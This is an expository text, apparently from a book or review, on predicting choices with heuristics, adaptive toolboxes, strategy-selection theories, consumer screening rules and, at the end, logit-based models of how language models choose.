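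Critics doubt that Centaur models human thinking. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that it lacks a theory and point to superhuman abilities, such as recalling strings of digits far longer than any person can. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the task instructions from the transcripts and found that Centaur still predicted better than the cognitive models in some tasks, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the answers. These objections matter more if Centaur is meant to explain choices than if it is used only to estimate a ceiling on how well they can be predicted, though a ceiling based on such patterns may not carry over to a new experiment.

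Binz, Akata and colleagues used Centaur to estimate the best achievable fit in a case study on choices between two products, each rated by four experts of known and unequal reliability. They had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, describe participants' behaviour as a rule, which was that people choose the product with more favourable ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This is tallying with one-reason decision making as a tie-breaker. The rule fitted the choices better than the older models for the task, which included take-the-best, equal weights and a weighted sum, but not as well as Centaur.

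The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In those cases, participants had gone against the count and followed a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average of the two heuristics. The new model fitted about as well as Centaur.

The final model does combine heuristics, but for these products their average works as a compensatory utility model with unequal weights. Suppose each favourable rating counts one point and the most reliable expert's counts an extra 1.5. That expert's rating then outweighs those of two others, by 2.5 to 2, but not those of three.

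Participants might instead have tallied sometimes and followed the best expert at other times. The two accounts predict different choices when all three other experts oppose the best one. Someone who adds up weighted ratings should almost never side with the best expert then, but someone who alternates between the heuristics should still do so whenever they use the one-reason rule. This test needs new participants because the researchers revised their model after looking at the choices it had failed to predict.

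## Can a theory with many heuristics be tested?

People may sometimes tally expert ratings and sometimes follow the best expert. On this view, both heuristics belong to an adaptive toolbox, the set of rules that a person has and chooses among according to the task. A toolbox can explain why more people follow take-the-best when information is expensive or time is short, but it can also be used to explain away failed predictions. When Birnbaum's students made choices that the priority heuristic did not predict, its inventors suggested that his problems had led the students to use other heuristics. If nobody has listed the heuristics or stated a rule for selecting among them, a researcher can explain almost any choice afterwards by finding a heuristic that fits it.

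Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, call this problem "strategy sprawl". They cite Ben Newell (2005) and Dougherty, Franco-Watkins and Thomas (2008), among others, as having raised it earlier, along with Todd and Gigerenzer, who helped to develop the toolbox idea. Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler complained in 2010 that a toolbox has unlimited space for further strategies. Glöckner and Betsch made the point in 2011 using the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a theory has more empirical content the more possible observations it rules out. Adding a heuristic to a toolbox can only reduce what the toolbox rules out.

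### What a toolbox rules out

Suppose a person makes eight choices between an option A and an option B, and five heuristics make these predictions:

| Heuristic | Predictions for the eight problems |
|---|---|
| 1 | A A A A A A A A |
| 2 | A A A A B B B B |
| 3 | A A B B A A B B |
| 4 | A B A B A B A B |
| 5 | B B B B B B B B |

Eight choices between two options can produce 2⁸ = 256 patterns. If everyone uses heuristic 1 without mistakes, only one pattern can occur. If people may also use heuristic 2 and may switch from problem to problem, 2⁴ = 16 patterns can occur, because people can answer either way on the four problems where the two heuristics disagree.

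| Heuristics in the toolbox | Patterns allowed if people stick to one heuristic | The same, with up to one mistake | Patterns allowed if people switch freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 (4%) | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 18 (7%) | 16 (6%) |
| 1 to 3 | 3 | 27 (11%) | 64 (25%) |
| 1 to 4 | 4 | 36 (14%) | 128 (50%) |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 45 (18%) | 256 (100%) |

With all five heuristics, the theory allows every pattern of choices, even though no heuristic has an adjustable parameter. This is mainly because people can switch freely between heuristics. A theory that people use heuristic 2 on the first four problems and heuristic 4 on the rest allows only one pattern, so it is as easy to refute as a theory with a single heuristic. A theory with many heuristics is therefore testable if it includes a rule for selecting among them.

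### Effort against accuracy

Beach and Mitchell proposed in 1978 that people select a strategy by weighing its advantages and disadvantages, mainly accuracy and effort. In 1988, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson confirmed some of this idea's predictions in experiments on risky choice. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, people used frugal heuristics that put the most probable outcome first. Under time pressure, they chose faster heuristics.

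The idea predicts the direction in which people will shift, but it does not explain how they weigh money, accuracy, effort and time. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, objects that nobody has worked out how people put these on one scale. People would also need a strategy for comparing strategies, and then another for choosing that one.

The share-buying experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks tests whether people compare costs and benefits in advance. Participants earned 7 pence for a correct choice and paid 1 penny for each of up to six cues. Someone who bought all six and was always right would earn 1 penny per choice, while someone who guessed without buying any would earn 3.5 pence on average. If people compared costs and benefits in advance, they should have bought few cues from the first trial. When Rieskamp estimated participants' initial preferences,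 14 of the 24 leaned towards a weighted sum of the cues and 10 towards take-the-best.

### Learning which strategy pays

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn which strategy to use from its results. In their theory of strategy selection learning, each strategy i has an expectancy q(i), a running score of how well the person expects it to do. The person selects strategies in proportion to these scores:

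pₜ(i) = qₜ(i) / Σⱼ qₜ(j)

After each choice, the score of the selected strategy changes by the payoff it produced:

qₜ(i) = qₜ₋₁(i) + Iₜ₋₁(i) · rₜ₋₁(i)

Here r is the payoff, and I is 1 for the selected strategy and 0 for the others. The starting scores are

q₁(i) = r(correct) · w · βᵢ

where r(correct) is the payoff for a correct answer and βᵢ is the person's initial preference for strategy i. The preferences add up to 1. A large w gives every strategy a large starting score, so new payoffs change the preferences slowly.

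For the share-buying experiment, Rieskamp's average estimates were 18 for w and 0.41 for the initial preference for take-the-best. The strategies therefore start with 7 × 18 = 126 points in total, 51.7 for take-the-best and 74.3 for the weighted sum. Suppose that in the first trial a participant buys one cue, follows take-the-best and is right. She earns 6 pence after paying for the cue, so take-the-best rises to 57.7 points and its probability goes from 41% to 57.7/132, or 43.7%. In the second trial she buys four cues, follows the weighted sum and is wrong. She loses 4 pence, so the weighted sum falls to 70.3 points and the probability of take-the-best rises to 57.7/128, or 45%.

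Predicting her third choice also requires the rate at which people misapply a strategy, which Rieskamp estimated at 18% on average. If the two strategies lead to different shares, she has a 47% chance (0.45 × 0.82 + 0.55 × 0.18) of choosing the one that take-the-best leads to.

Over the whole experiment, the theory gave the participants' actual choices an average probability of 71%, compared with 74% to 79% in Rieskamp and Otto's own studies. Rieskamp fitted three parameters to each participant's choices, so the 71% measures how well the theory fits those choices, although the forecast for each trial used only the choices and payoffs before it. He concluded that the frugality Newell's team saw at the end of the experiment resulted from learning. He also warned that nobody can observe which strategy a person has selected. Under the theory, a strategy counts as selected if the choice matches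 its prediction, and a model without strategies might describe the same choices better.

The theory also explains why participants in an experiment by Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer adapted only slowly when the environment changed. A comparison of costs and benefits does not explain this. If the participant above earned 6 pence with take-the-best another hundred times, the score of take-the-best would reach 657.7. If take-the-best then stopped earning money, the weighted sum would need 98 successful uses to catch up.

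### Choosing by the features of the problem

Strategy selection learning gives each strategy one score for the whole environment. It can predict that someone will use take-the-best on 70% of problems, but not on which ones. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), propose instead that people learn to predict from a problem's visible features how well each strategy will do and how long it will take. For gambles, the features might be the number of options and how unequal the probabilities are. The person then applies payoff minus cost, the standard of resource-rational analysis, to each problem separately and selects the strategy s with the highest value of computation:

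VOC(s, problem) = E[U(s(problem)) − γ · T(s, problem)]

U is the utility of the action the strategy leads to, T is the time it takes, and γ is the price of time. Suppose two kinds of gambles are equally common, and two strategies earn these points on average:

| Strategy | One outcome much more likely | All outcomes equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Check only the most likely outcome (5 seconds) | 90 | 50 |
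| Weigh everything (20 seconds) | 95 | 95 |

If each second spent deciding deducts one point, the quick rule earns 85 points on the first kind of gamble and 45 on the second, while weighing everything earns 75 on both. A person who keeps one score per strategy learns that weighing everything averages 75 points and the quick rule 65, and will gradually favour weighing everything on all gambles. A person who attends to the probabilities uses the quick rule on the first kind and weighs everything on the second, averaging 80 points. If time pressure raises the deduction to four points a second, the quick rule earns 70 and 30 and weighing everything earns 15 on both, so the same person now uses the quick rule throughout. Payne, Bettman and Johnson found these shifts.

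Lieder and Griffiths's earlier paper *When to use which heuristic* (2015) reports that theories with one score per strategy can explain how people adapt to an environment where all the problems are of one type. When the types are mixed, people switch strategies from one decision to the next, and only the metareasoning model explained this. The 2017 paper adds that people can learn from limited experience which sorting method suits each list, and that four new experiments confirmed predictions specific to the model.

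This selection rule greatly reduces what a toolbox allows, because once a person has learned, they should use the same strategy for problems with the same features. But the modeller still has to choose the features, the strategies and how heavily to weigh time. A feature added after seeing the data can excuse a failure as easily as an extra heuristic can. In 2011, Julian Marewski and Lael Schooler proposed a further restriction, that people choose only among the strategies a situation permits, which are often few. For example, a person who recognizes both cities cannot use recognition to choose between them.

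### A penalty for each extra tool

When there is no testable rule for selecting strategies, Scheibehenne and colleagues penalize toolboxes for their size. They add a parameter β, the probability of using one strategy rather than another, and compare models by the Bayes factor. This is the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the data, each averaged over all the parameter values the model allowed beforehand.

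Suppose rules A and B disagree on ten problems, and nobody makes mistakes. If all ten choices match A, a model in which the person uses only A gives this result a probability of 1. A toolbox model, in which the person uses A with probability β on each problem and B otherwise, gives it β¹⁰, which averages 1/11 if every β from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The data therefore favour the single rule by 11 to 1, because the toolbox also gave probability to results that did not occur. If five choices match each rule, the toolbox gives those ten choices a probability of only 1/2,772, but the data still favour it because the single-rule model gives them a probability of 0.

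Scheibehenne and colleagues checked whether the method recovers the truth by simulating people whose strategies they knew:

| Simulated person | Choices | Choices made at random | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses A | 80 | none | 40 to 1 for A alone |
| Uses A 64 times and B 16 times | 80 | none | 19 to 1 for the toolbox |
| Uses A and B equally | 80 | none | over a million to 1 for the toolbox |
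| Always uses A | 80 | half | 4 to 1 for A alone |
| Uses A and B equally | 80 | half | 8 to 1 for the toolbox |
| Uses A and B equally | 160 | half | 84 to 1 for the toolbox |

The method points to the right model in every row, but with 80 choices the evidence for the single rule cannot exceed 40 to 1. The two rules' predictions were unrelated, so they disagreed on about 40 of the problems. Repeating the ten-problem calculation for 40 problems gives a similar limit of 41 to 1. More choices would raise the limit. If every choice is random, the method cannot tell the models apart.

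They then applied it to data from Rieskamp and Otto, whose participants chose between pairs of options described by six cues and received feedback that rewarded either take-the-best or the weighted sum. Where the feedback rewarded take-the-best, a toolbox of both strategies described 16 of 20 people better than take-the-best alone. Where it rewarded the weighted sum, the weighted sum alone described 14 of 20 better than the toolbox. Adding tallying as a third tool mostly did not improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. The toolbox also described 16 of 20 people in one group and 19 of 20 in the other better than an exemplar model, in which people compare each new case with similar ones they remember. The test favoured the toolbox, though, because the feedback had trained people in the strategies it contained.

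The method can mislead when researchers apply it to groups. Scheibehenne and colleagues simulated 20 people, 18 who always used A and two who always used B. When these people made few mistakes, the evidence favoured the toolbox by more than a million to 1, although nobody ever switched. Strong evidence for a toolbox at the group level may therefore mean only that people differ from one another.

They also reanalysed an experiment with an explicit selection rule. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues had taught people to use wind speed to predict how fast a wildfire spreads. The true relation was U-shaped, and the colour of each item usually showed which half of the U it belonged to. People could learn either one curve or two straight lines, using the colour to choose between the lines. The two lines described 8 of 24 people better than the curve did. When the colours were random, the curve was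 better for all but one participant. The model fixed in advance which line applied to each item, so this is a much stricter test than estimating β afterwards.

### One mechanism instead of many

Another response to having too many strategies is to replace the toolbox with one process that has an adjustable setting, which Newell called an adjustable spanner. In evidence-accumulation models, a person looks at cues one at a time, adds up the evidence and stops when one option's lead reaches an adjustable threshold. A cue with validity v can add ln(v/(1 − v)), the logarithm of its odds of being right, to the evidence for the option it favours. Suppose three cues have validities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and the first favours the left option while the other two favour the right one.

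| Cues examined | Evidence for the left option |
|---|---|
| First | 2.20 |
| First and second | 0.81 |
| All three | −0.04 |

With a threshold of 2, the person stops after one cue and chooses left, as someone using take-the-best would. With a threshold of 3, she never reaches the threshold, so she looks at all three cues and chooses right, as someone using the weighted sum would. The two heuristics are then ends of one scale, and time pressure or the price of information can move people along it.

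Parallel constraint satisfaction, the model that Glöckner and Betsch favour, has no threshold. Cues and options are nodes in a network. Each cue passes activation to the options it supports and receives some back, so the leading option strengthens the cues that support it. The process ends when the activations settle. If the links to the cues are very unequal in strength, the network makes the same choices as take-the-best. But it uses all the information present and takes longer to settle when the cues conflict. Hilbig found that pattern with gambles, where students took longest to choose when the reasons were evenly divided.

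In 2011, Lee and Newell compared an accumulation model with a simple toolbox in which each person uses either take-the-best or the weighted sum, and concluded in favour of the accumulation model. In 2014, Söllner, Bröder, Glöckner and Betsch ran a more direct test by showing participants extra information that a user of take-the-best should ignore. People who seemed to be using take-the-best did not ignore it. Depending on its content, they then looked up more or less information, sometimes chose the other option, and reported more or less confidence.

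A defender of the toolbox can reply that the free information may have prompted people to switch strategies, but this counts as a prediction only if a selection rule implies the switch beforehand. Single-mechanism models must meet the same requirement. If the threshold can differ on every problem, the accumulation model in the example allows both answers, just as free switching between two heuristics does. It rules out more than the toolbox only if each person keeps one threshold or a stated rule governs how the threshold changes.

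### Asking people for their reasons

People's choices alone are often consistent with many heuristics. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, tried to narrow down the possibilities by asking people why they chose as they did. In Berlin, 86 adults made 20 choices between lotteries, 16 of them from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, and after each choice they typed how and why they had made it. The researchers listed 47 possible reasons, such as a preference for the lottery with the better minimum outcome. The language model Qwen3 then rated its confidence that each report expressed each reason.

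It identified a median of seven reasons per choice, and in 95% of cases people had chosen the option that most of these reasons favoured. The 95% figure is a check on the classification, not a forecast, because people wrote the reports after choosing and may have written them to justify the choice. To forecast choices, the researchers set aside a fifth of them and predicted these from the reasons people had given for the others.

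| Basis of the forecast | Held-out choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Reasons people gave overall | 65.1% |
| Reasons the same person gave on other problems | 65.1% |
| Reasons people gave on the same problem | 76.3% |
| Prospect theory, parameters from 1992 | 74.8% |
| Prospect theory, fitted to these data | 73.1% |

Knowing the problem helped a lot, but knowing a person's usual reasons did not help at all. This supports the toolbox view that people match their rule to the task, and counts against models in which each person has one favourite heuristic. TU Dresden's *New preprint* (2025), which announced an earlier version of the study, claimed that the method was more accurate than prospect theory, but the published paper describes the two as on par in accuracy.

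The comparison favours the reasons in one respect. The held-out choices came from the same 20 problems, so the forecaster already had reports from about 69 other people on each problem. A new lottery would have no such reports, but prospect theory could still make a prediction. Fuławka and colleagues acknowledge that they do not offer a theory of strategy selection.

The researchers also made forecasts without the reports, counting a reason as used whenever it agreed with the choice. For forecasts by problem, these were just as accurate. But they relied on the equivalent of about 40 equally common reasons on average, compared with 25 with the reports. With 47 reasons available, a researcher who has only the choices can exclude very few of them.

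Other work suggests that such reports deserve some trust. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compares people's accounts of how they chose with models of their choices in five studies, and finds that the accounts varied but were often highly accurate. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, a 2025 preprint, covers 44,038 risky choices by people who thought aloud while deciding. Language models that analysed the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models, but only when given the person's spoken thoughts from that choice.

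The Berlin reports contain a hint of a selection rule. When both lotteries were risky and had similar probabilities, people mostly gave reasons about the amounts. When one option was certain, they mostly gave reasons that favour safety. Someone could write these patterns as conditions and test them on lotteries that were not in the study.

### A result that would count against a toolbox

No experiment can refute the bare claim that people have several heuristics, because that claim rules out no result. Evidence can count against the theory only if researchers specify the heuristics and the rule for selecting among them before observing people's choices. The selection rule fails if changing the feature that is supposed to trigger a switch between heuristics does not change what people choose or what information they look up. The list of heuristics fails if people respond to information that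 every heuristic listed for that situation ignores, as they did in the experiment by Söllner and colleagues.

Adding a fourth cue, also with a validity of 0.70, to the three cues in the accumulation example would make it possible to test a toolbox that contains take-the-best and the weighted sum. The 0.90 cue has a weight of 2.20, the 0.80 cue 1.39 and each 0.70 cue 0.85, so the later cues can together outweigh either of the first two. Suppose the selection rule depends only on the price of information. A user of take-the-best stops at the first cue that favours an option, while a user of the weighted sum continues after either of the first two cues because the remaining cues could still change the answer. At any given price, someone who alternates between the two strategies at random should therefore stop about as often when the 0.80 cue is the first to favour an option as when the 0.90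 cue is. In an accumulation model with a threshold of 2, the person stops after the 0.90 cue but continues after the 0.80 cue.

This toolbox would be wrong if the same people reliably stopped after the stronger cue and kept searching after the weaker one. In Newell's experiment, the participants who did not always follow take-the-best's stopping rule still followed it in 70% of their choices, stopping at the first cue that favoured a share. If the first such cue was weaker in the other 30%, that would be a first sign that the toolbox is wrong. A defender could add a third heuristic that stops only after strong cues, but the larger toolbox would have to predict new participants' choices well enough to offset the penalty for its size.

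## Do simple screening rules predict what consumers consider?

Marketing researchers have proposed that shoppers who face many products discard most of them with a simple rule, then compare the few that remain, weighing good points against bad ones. The products left after the first stage form the consideration set.

Screening saves a lot of effort. Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, showed students 32 smartphones described by seven features and let some of them pick out the phones they would seriously consider. On average they kept six or seven. Someone who studies every feature of every phone reads 32 × 7 = 224 pieces of information, while someone who screens on price and keeps six phones reads 32 prices and 36 other features, or 68 pieces. John Hauser argues in *Consideration-set heuristics* that such screening is rational when there are many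 products or many features. However, a shopper who screens on price can miss a phone that costs slightly more than the limit and is better in every other way.

### Five rules and five phones

| Phone | Price | Brand | Screen | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | Samsung | 6.1 inches | 20 hours |
| B | 400 | Nokia | 6.7 inches | 30 hours |
| C | 600 | Samsung | 6.7 inches | 24 hours |
| D | 900 | Apple | 6.7 inches | 30 hours |
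| E | 350 | Nokia | 5.8 inches | 16 hours |

Shoppers with different screening rules would consider different phones:

| Rule | How a shopper might apply it | Considers |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive: a phone must meet every requirement | At most 700, at least 6 inches, at least 20 hours | A, B, C |
| Disjunctive: one requirement is enough | Under 300, or at least 30 hours | A, B, D |
| Lexicographic: rank on one feature, break ties with the next | Samsung before Nokia before Apple, then the lower price; keep the top two | A, C |
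| Elimination by aspects: discard phones one requirement at a time | Discard those over 700, then those under 6.5 inches; stop when two remain | B, C |
| Disjunction of conjunctions: meet all the requirements on any one of several lists | Samsung at 700 or less, or at least 6.5 inches with at least 30 hours | A, B, C, D |

An aspect is a yes-or-no property, such as "Samsung" or "costs more than 700". In Amos Tversky's original 1972 version of elimination by aspects, people pick the next aspect at random, with a higher chance of picking important ones. Yee and colleagues use a fixed order instead.

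We can rarely infer a shopper's rule from their consideration set alone. The last shopper in the table considers every phone except E, but someone whose only requirement is at least 20 hours of battery life would do the same. A Nokia for 800 with a 6.1-inch screen and 25 hours of battery life would distinguish the two rules, because only the second shopper would consider it.

### Inferring the rule from choices

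*A choice model with conjunctive, disjunctive, and compensatory screening rules* (Gilbride and Allenby, 2004) gives each person a set of thresholds and a set of weights. The person never chooses a product that the thresholds screen out, and compares the rest by a weighted sum plus a random error.

Each choice limits what the thresholds can be. Under a conjunctive rule, someone who once chose a phone priced at 600 cannot have a price limit of 500. Rejections are weaker evidence, but several together can be strong. Suppose someone's weights imply a 60% chance of choosing phone D each time it is on offer, and they pass it over four times. Without a price limit, the probability of this is 0.4⁴, or about 0.026, while with a limit below 900 it is certain. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 39 to 1 in favour of a limit. In practice the weights are unknown too,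 so a computer draws thresholds and weights in turn, many thousands of times, drawing values that explain the choices better more often.

Estimates of how many people screen can be unstable. According to Yee and colleagues, Gilbride and Allenby estimated that 92% of the people in their camera study screened on at least one feature. Wamhoff and Baumgartner (2021), in *A CBC-approach accounting to screening from both sides*, re-estimated the conjunctive model on the camera data (302 people with 12 choices each) and got 72%.

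Yee and colleagues estimate lexicographic rules by searching for the order of aspects that best reproduces a person's ranking. The smartphones in their study had 16 aspects, which can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Checking every order would have taken an estimated 14 years per person on their laptop.

They avoided this because an aspect can only decide between phones that tie on every earlier aspect. Suppose "under 500" and "Samsung" are the first two aspects, in either order. If only phones B and E tie on both, "large screen" in third place can only decide between B and E. The number of errors an aspect adds therefore depends on which aspects precede it, not on their order. The program finds the best order for every pair of aspects, uses those results to find the best order for every set of three, and so on. Sixteen aspects form only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets, and the search took less than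 two seconds per person. The method is named after the greedoid, the mathematical structure that makes this kind of step-by-step search possible.

Disjunctions of conjunctions need another safeguard. A modeller can reproduce any consideration set perfectly by writing a separate list of requirements for each phone in it, but this rule predicts nothing about new phones. In 2010, Hauser, Toubia, Evgeniou, Befurt and Dzyabura proposed estimating such rules with a penalty for complexity. Suppose a rule gets one point for each list and one for each wrongly classified phone, and the lowest score is best. One list with three errors scores 4, two lists with one error score 3, and six lists without errors score 6, so the modeller keeps the two lists. In their tests on satellite navigation devices, simple rules of this kind outperformed ten other methods at predicting which devices people would consider.

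### What an additive model can imitate

An additive model can reproduce a lexicographic order if its weights fall steeply enough, as the camera buyer's did. With 16 aspects, if each weight is half the one before, the largest is 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the smallest. An additive model can also reproduce conjunctive and disjunctive rules, even with equal weights. If there are three requirements and a phone gets one point for each one it meets, a cutoff of three points is a conjunctive rule and a cutoff of one point is a disjunctive rule.

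No additive model can reproduce some disjunctions of conjunctions. The shopper in the table accepts a phone that meets only the brand and price requirements, and one that meets only the screen and battery requirements. They reject one that meets only brand and screen, or only price and battery. Suppose an additive model gives brand, price, screen and battery the weights b, p, s and t, and accepts a phone when the weights of the requirements it meets add up to at least K. The two acceptances require b + p ≥ K and s + t ≥ K, so the four weights must add up to at least 2K. The two rejections require b + s < K and p + t < K, so the same weights must also add up to less than 2K, which is impossible.

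An unrestricted additive model can reproduce the predictions of the other rules, so if a lexicographic model predicts better, the additive model's weights must be badly estimated.

To find out whether people make trade-offs, Yee and colleagues also tested an additive model in which no weight can be more than q times any other. With q = 1, all weights are equal, as in tallying, and with no limit on q the model is unrestricted. They used q = 4 for their main comparison because it distinguished reasonably well between simulated people who made trade-offs and those who didn't.

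This restriction also excludes some compensatory rules. Someone who trades price against screen size but doesn't care about brand gives brand a weight of zero, and any positive weight is more than four times zero. The restricted model can therefore make poor predictions for this person, even though they use a compensatory rule for everything they care about.

### Tests on new choices

In the smartphone study, 339 students ranked all 32 phones or only the ones they would consider. After an unrelated puzzle task, they ranked two new sets of four phones. Yee and colleagues also reanalysed a study by Peter Lenk and others, in which 201 people rated 16 computers described by 13 yes-or-no features, then rated four new ones. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two new products a person preferred, and which of four they liked best. Guessing would be right 50% and 25%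 of the time.

| Model | Phones: pairs | Phones: favourite | Computers: pairs | Computers: favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic by aspects | 74.5% | 59.7% | 79.0% | 68.6% |
| Additive, unrestricted | 74.3% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 69.2% |
| Additive, q = 4 | about 70% | about 49% | 66.4% | 55.2% |

The lexicographic model clearly beat the restricted additive model in both studies. It predicted more favourites than the unrestricted model among the phones but fewer pairs among the computers. It did at least as well as the unrestricted model for 49% of the phone respondents and 62% of the computer respondents. A stricter lexicographic model, in which people must rank all the brands before moving on to another feature, predicted only 65.8% of phone pairs. People who decide lexicographically therefore seem to mix features, for example by rejecting a high price, then accepting phones that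 flip open, then small ones.

Wamhoff and Baumgartner compared Gilbride and Allenby's conjunctive screening model with an unrestricted additive model on three products. They estimated the models from 10 or 12 choices per person and used them to predict two more. People could also choose none of the products.

| Product | People | Products per choice | Additive model | Screening, then additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
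| Smartphones | 148 | 3 | 58.2% | 62.0% |
| Printers | 121 | 4 | 56.3% | 58.5% |
| Cameras | 302 | 6 | 44.2% | 45.6% |

Screening rules improved predictions each time, but only by the equivalent of about 11 of 296 smartphone choices, 5 of 242 printer choices and 8 of 604 camera choices.

Their own version of the model adds maximum thresholds, so that people can also reject a camera for being too cheap. It predicted new camera choices about as well as the version with minimum thresholds only, at 45.2%. But the minimum-only version implies that people reject cameras above their price limit and slightly prefer the more expensive ones among the rest. The version with both kinds of threshold implies that about two thirds of people reject very cheap cameras, and that people prefer lower prices among the rest. A forecaster could use either version, but a camera maker deciding whether to cut its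 prices needs to know which is right.

### When people reject most products

A forecast of which products people will consider can be right most of the time and still be useless to a manufacturer. In the smartphone study, people who could screen considered about a fifth of the phones, so predicting that they would reject every phone would be right about 80% of the time.

An information measure corrects for this by quantifying how much a forecast reduces the uncertainty about each product. Suppose a person considers 6 of 32 phones. If you know only that number, your uncertainty about any one phone is 0.70 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin flip. A forecaster names eight phones, and the person considers four of them. The uncertainty is then 1 bit for each named phone and 0.41 bits for each of the other 24, of which the person considers two. The average is 0.56 bits, so the forecast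 removes about 20% of the uncertainty.

| Forecast | Phones classified correctly | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| The person considers none | 26 of 32 (81%) | 0% |
| Names eight, four of them correctly | 26 of 32 (81%) | 20% |
| Names six, four of them correctly | 28 of 32 (88%) | 30% |

Hauser, Toubia and colleagues reported both hit rates and an information measure, and their simple rules did best on both.

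The tests in which people choose their favourite don't have this problem. But Wamhoff and Baumgartner could not score the new choices by log-likelihood, on which deviance is based, because people sometimes chose products that the screening model had ruled out. So, like Gilbride and Allenby, they reported hit rates and the average predicted probability of the actual choice.

### Consideration in real markets

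Survey researchers can ask people what they would consider, but sales records usually show only what they bought. Economists handle this by adding up over every possible consideration set C:

P(j) = Σ P(C) · P(j | C)

P(j) is the probability that a person buys product j, P(C) is the probability that they consider exactly the products in C, and P(j | C) is the probability that they then choose j. *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* describes models that separate P(C) from P(j | C) as generalizing standard choice models, which assume that people consider every product. The paper notes that the distinction matters for policies such as moving people into cheaper insurance plans by default.

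Suppose an insurance plan has 10% of the market. Perhaps everyone considers it and 10% prefer it, or only 20% consider it and half of them prefer it. Advertising the plan to everyone would change nothing in the first case, but could raise its share to 50% in the second if the people who don't yet consider it have similar tastes.

Price changes can help tell these cases apart. If everyone compares plans A and B, and only the difference in price matters, raising A's price by 10 should move as many people to B as lowering B's price by 10. If the increase moves 8% of people and the cut moves only 2%, some of A's customers probably don't look at B until their own plan becomes more expensive. This would be evidence against full consideration but not for any particular screening rule, because people may have rejected B for its price or never heard of it.

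*Discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention* (2023) derives consideration sets from the effort of processing information, much as resource-rational analysis derives heuristics. In this model, which products people consider depends on what else is available. A shopper with a fixed price limit of 700 would consider nothing in a shop where every phone costs more. If the limit is only a way of saving attention, it should rise in that shop.

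### When screening rules win

In the smartphone study, the lexicographic model predicted significantly better than the restricted additive model for people who had ranked all 32 phones, but not for those who had first picked out the ones they would consider. This is the opposite of what the two-stage account suggests, which is that lexicographic rules should do best where people screen. Yee and colleagues suggest that more effortful tasks lead people to use simpler rules. Without the option of sorting the phones first, ranking all of them took 8.75 minutes, compared with 3.75 minutes for the task that began with picking out phones to consider. But a full ranking also gives the model 496 pairs to learn from, while the shorter task gave 183 on average. The new task used to test predictions asked people to rank four phones, not say which they would consider, so it did not directly test predictions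 of consideration sets.

Showing people 16 phones instead of 32 in the screening task made no significant difference to which model did better. The number of features may matter more. In an online survey, 142 people, recruited largely among students in Regensburg, ranked and rated 18 skiing jackets with six features. When people ranked the jackets, an additive model estimated by ordinary regression got 16.1% of new pairs wrong, compared with 18.7% for the lexicographic model. When people rated them, the additive model got 15.2% wrong and the lexicographic model 20.3%. Price and waterproofness mattered far more than the other features, and people can manage a trade-off between two features.

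The lexicographic model still predicted better for 50 of the 142 people when they ranked the jackets, and for 36 when they rated them. Only 16 people were in both groups, compared with about 13 expected by chance, so a forecaster could not have used one task to identify who would follow a lexicographic rule in the other. Experience didn't identify them either, since the additive model also predicted better for the 27 skiing instructors in the sample.

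On this evidence, lexicographic and screening rules predict clearly better than additive models whose weights must be similar, and at best slightly better than additive models with unrestricted weights. They are most likely to have an advantage when there are many features and some products have a property that many people won't accept. But Wamhoff and Baumgartner note that survey researchers usually choose moderate prices and features, and run pretests to avoid anything that respondents would reject outright. These choices make it harder for a screening rule to show an advantage.

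The two kinds of model would differ most on products outside that range. If the maker of phone D doubles its battery life, an additive model predicts that more people will buy it. But a shopper with a price limit of 700 still won't consider it, and such limits may be common. According to the rules estimated in the smartphone study, 49% of the students eliminated phones that cost $499 as one of their first three steps.

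## Do heuristics or utility models better predict language models' choices?

Shoppers can now let an agent that runs on a language model choose a phone for them. Researchers study how language models choose much as they study people, by describing the options in a prompt and recording which one the model picks. A model can answer thousands of these questions at little cost. This weakens the main argument for predicting choices with simple rules, because fixed rules have the largest advantage when data are scarce. But a model's answers can change with the order or wording of the options, so a utility model fitted to one prompt may fail on the next.

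### Why every one-token choice has the logit form

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between investment portfolios. In their example, one offers an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, and the other 12% with 20%. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so the model's next token, a word or piece of a word, is its choice. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and draws the next token with probability

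P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i. The temperature τ is a setting that makes the draw more random as it rises. For two options, this is the softmax choice rule with logits in place of values and 1/τ in place of θ. Buchanan and Foster prove that it is equivalent to a random utility model, in which an agent adds a random error to the utility of each option and takes the largest total. Economists have to infer a person's utilities from choices. With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are public, researchers can read the logits directly.

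The equivalence holds however the model computes its logits. If a network carried out take-the-best and gave the winner a high score, its choices would still have the logit form. Choices from a single menu cannot refute the utility account, because any pair of probabilities corresponds to some difference in logits. For example, a model that picks X over Y 73% of the time has a logit difference of 1. The ranking within one menu is also transitive, since each option has a logit.

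The utility account can be tested when the same options appear in several menus. Suppose X beats Y by 1 logit in one prompt and Y beats Z by 1 logit in another. If utilities are fixed, X must beat Z by 2 logits, so the model should pick X over Z 88% of the time. If it usually picks Z, no fixed utilities explain its choices.

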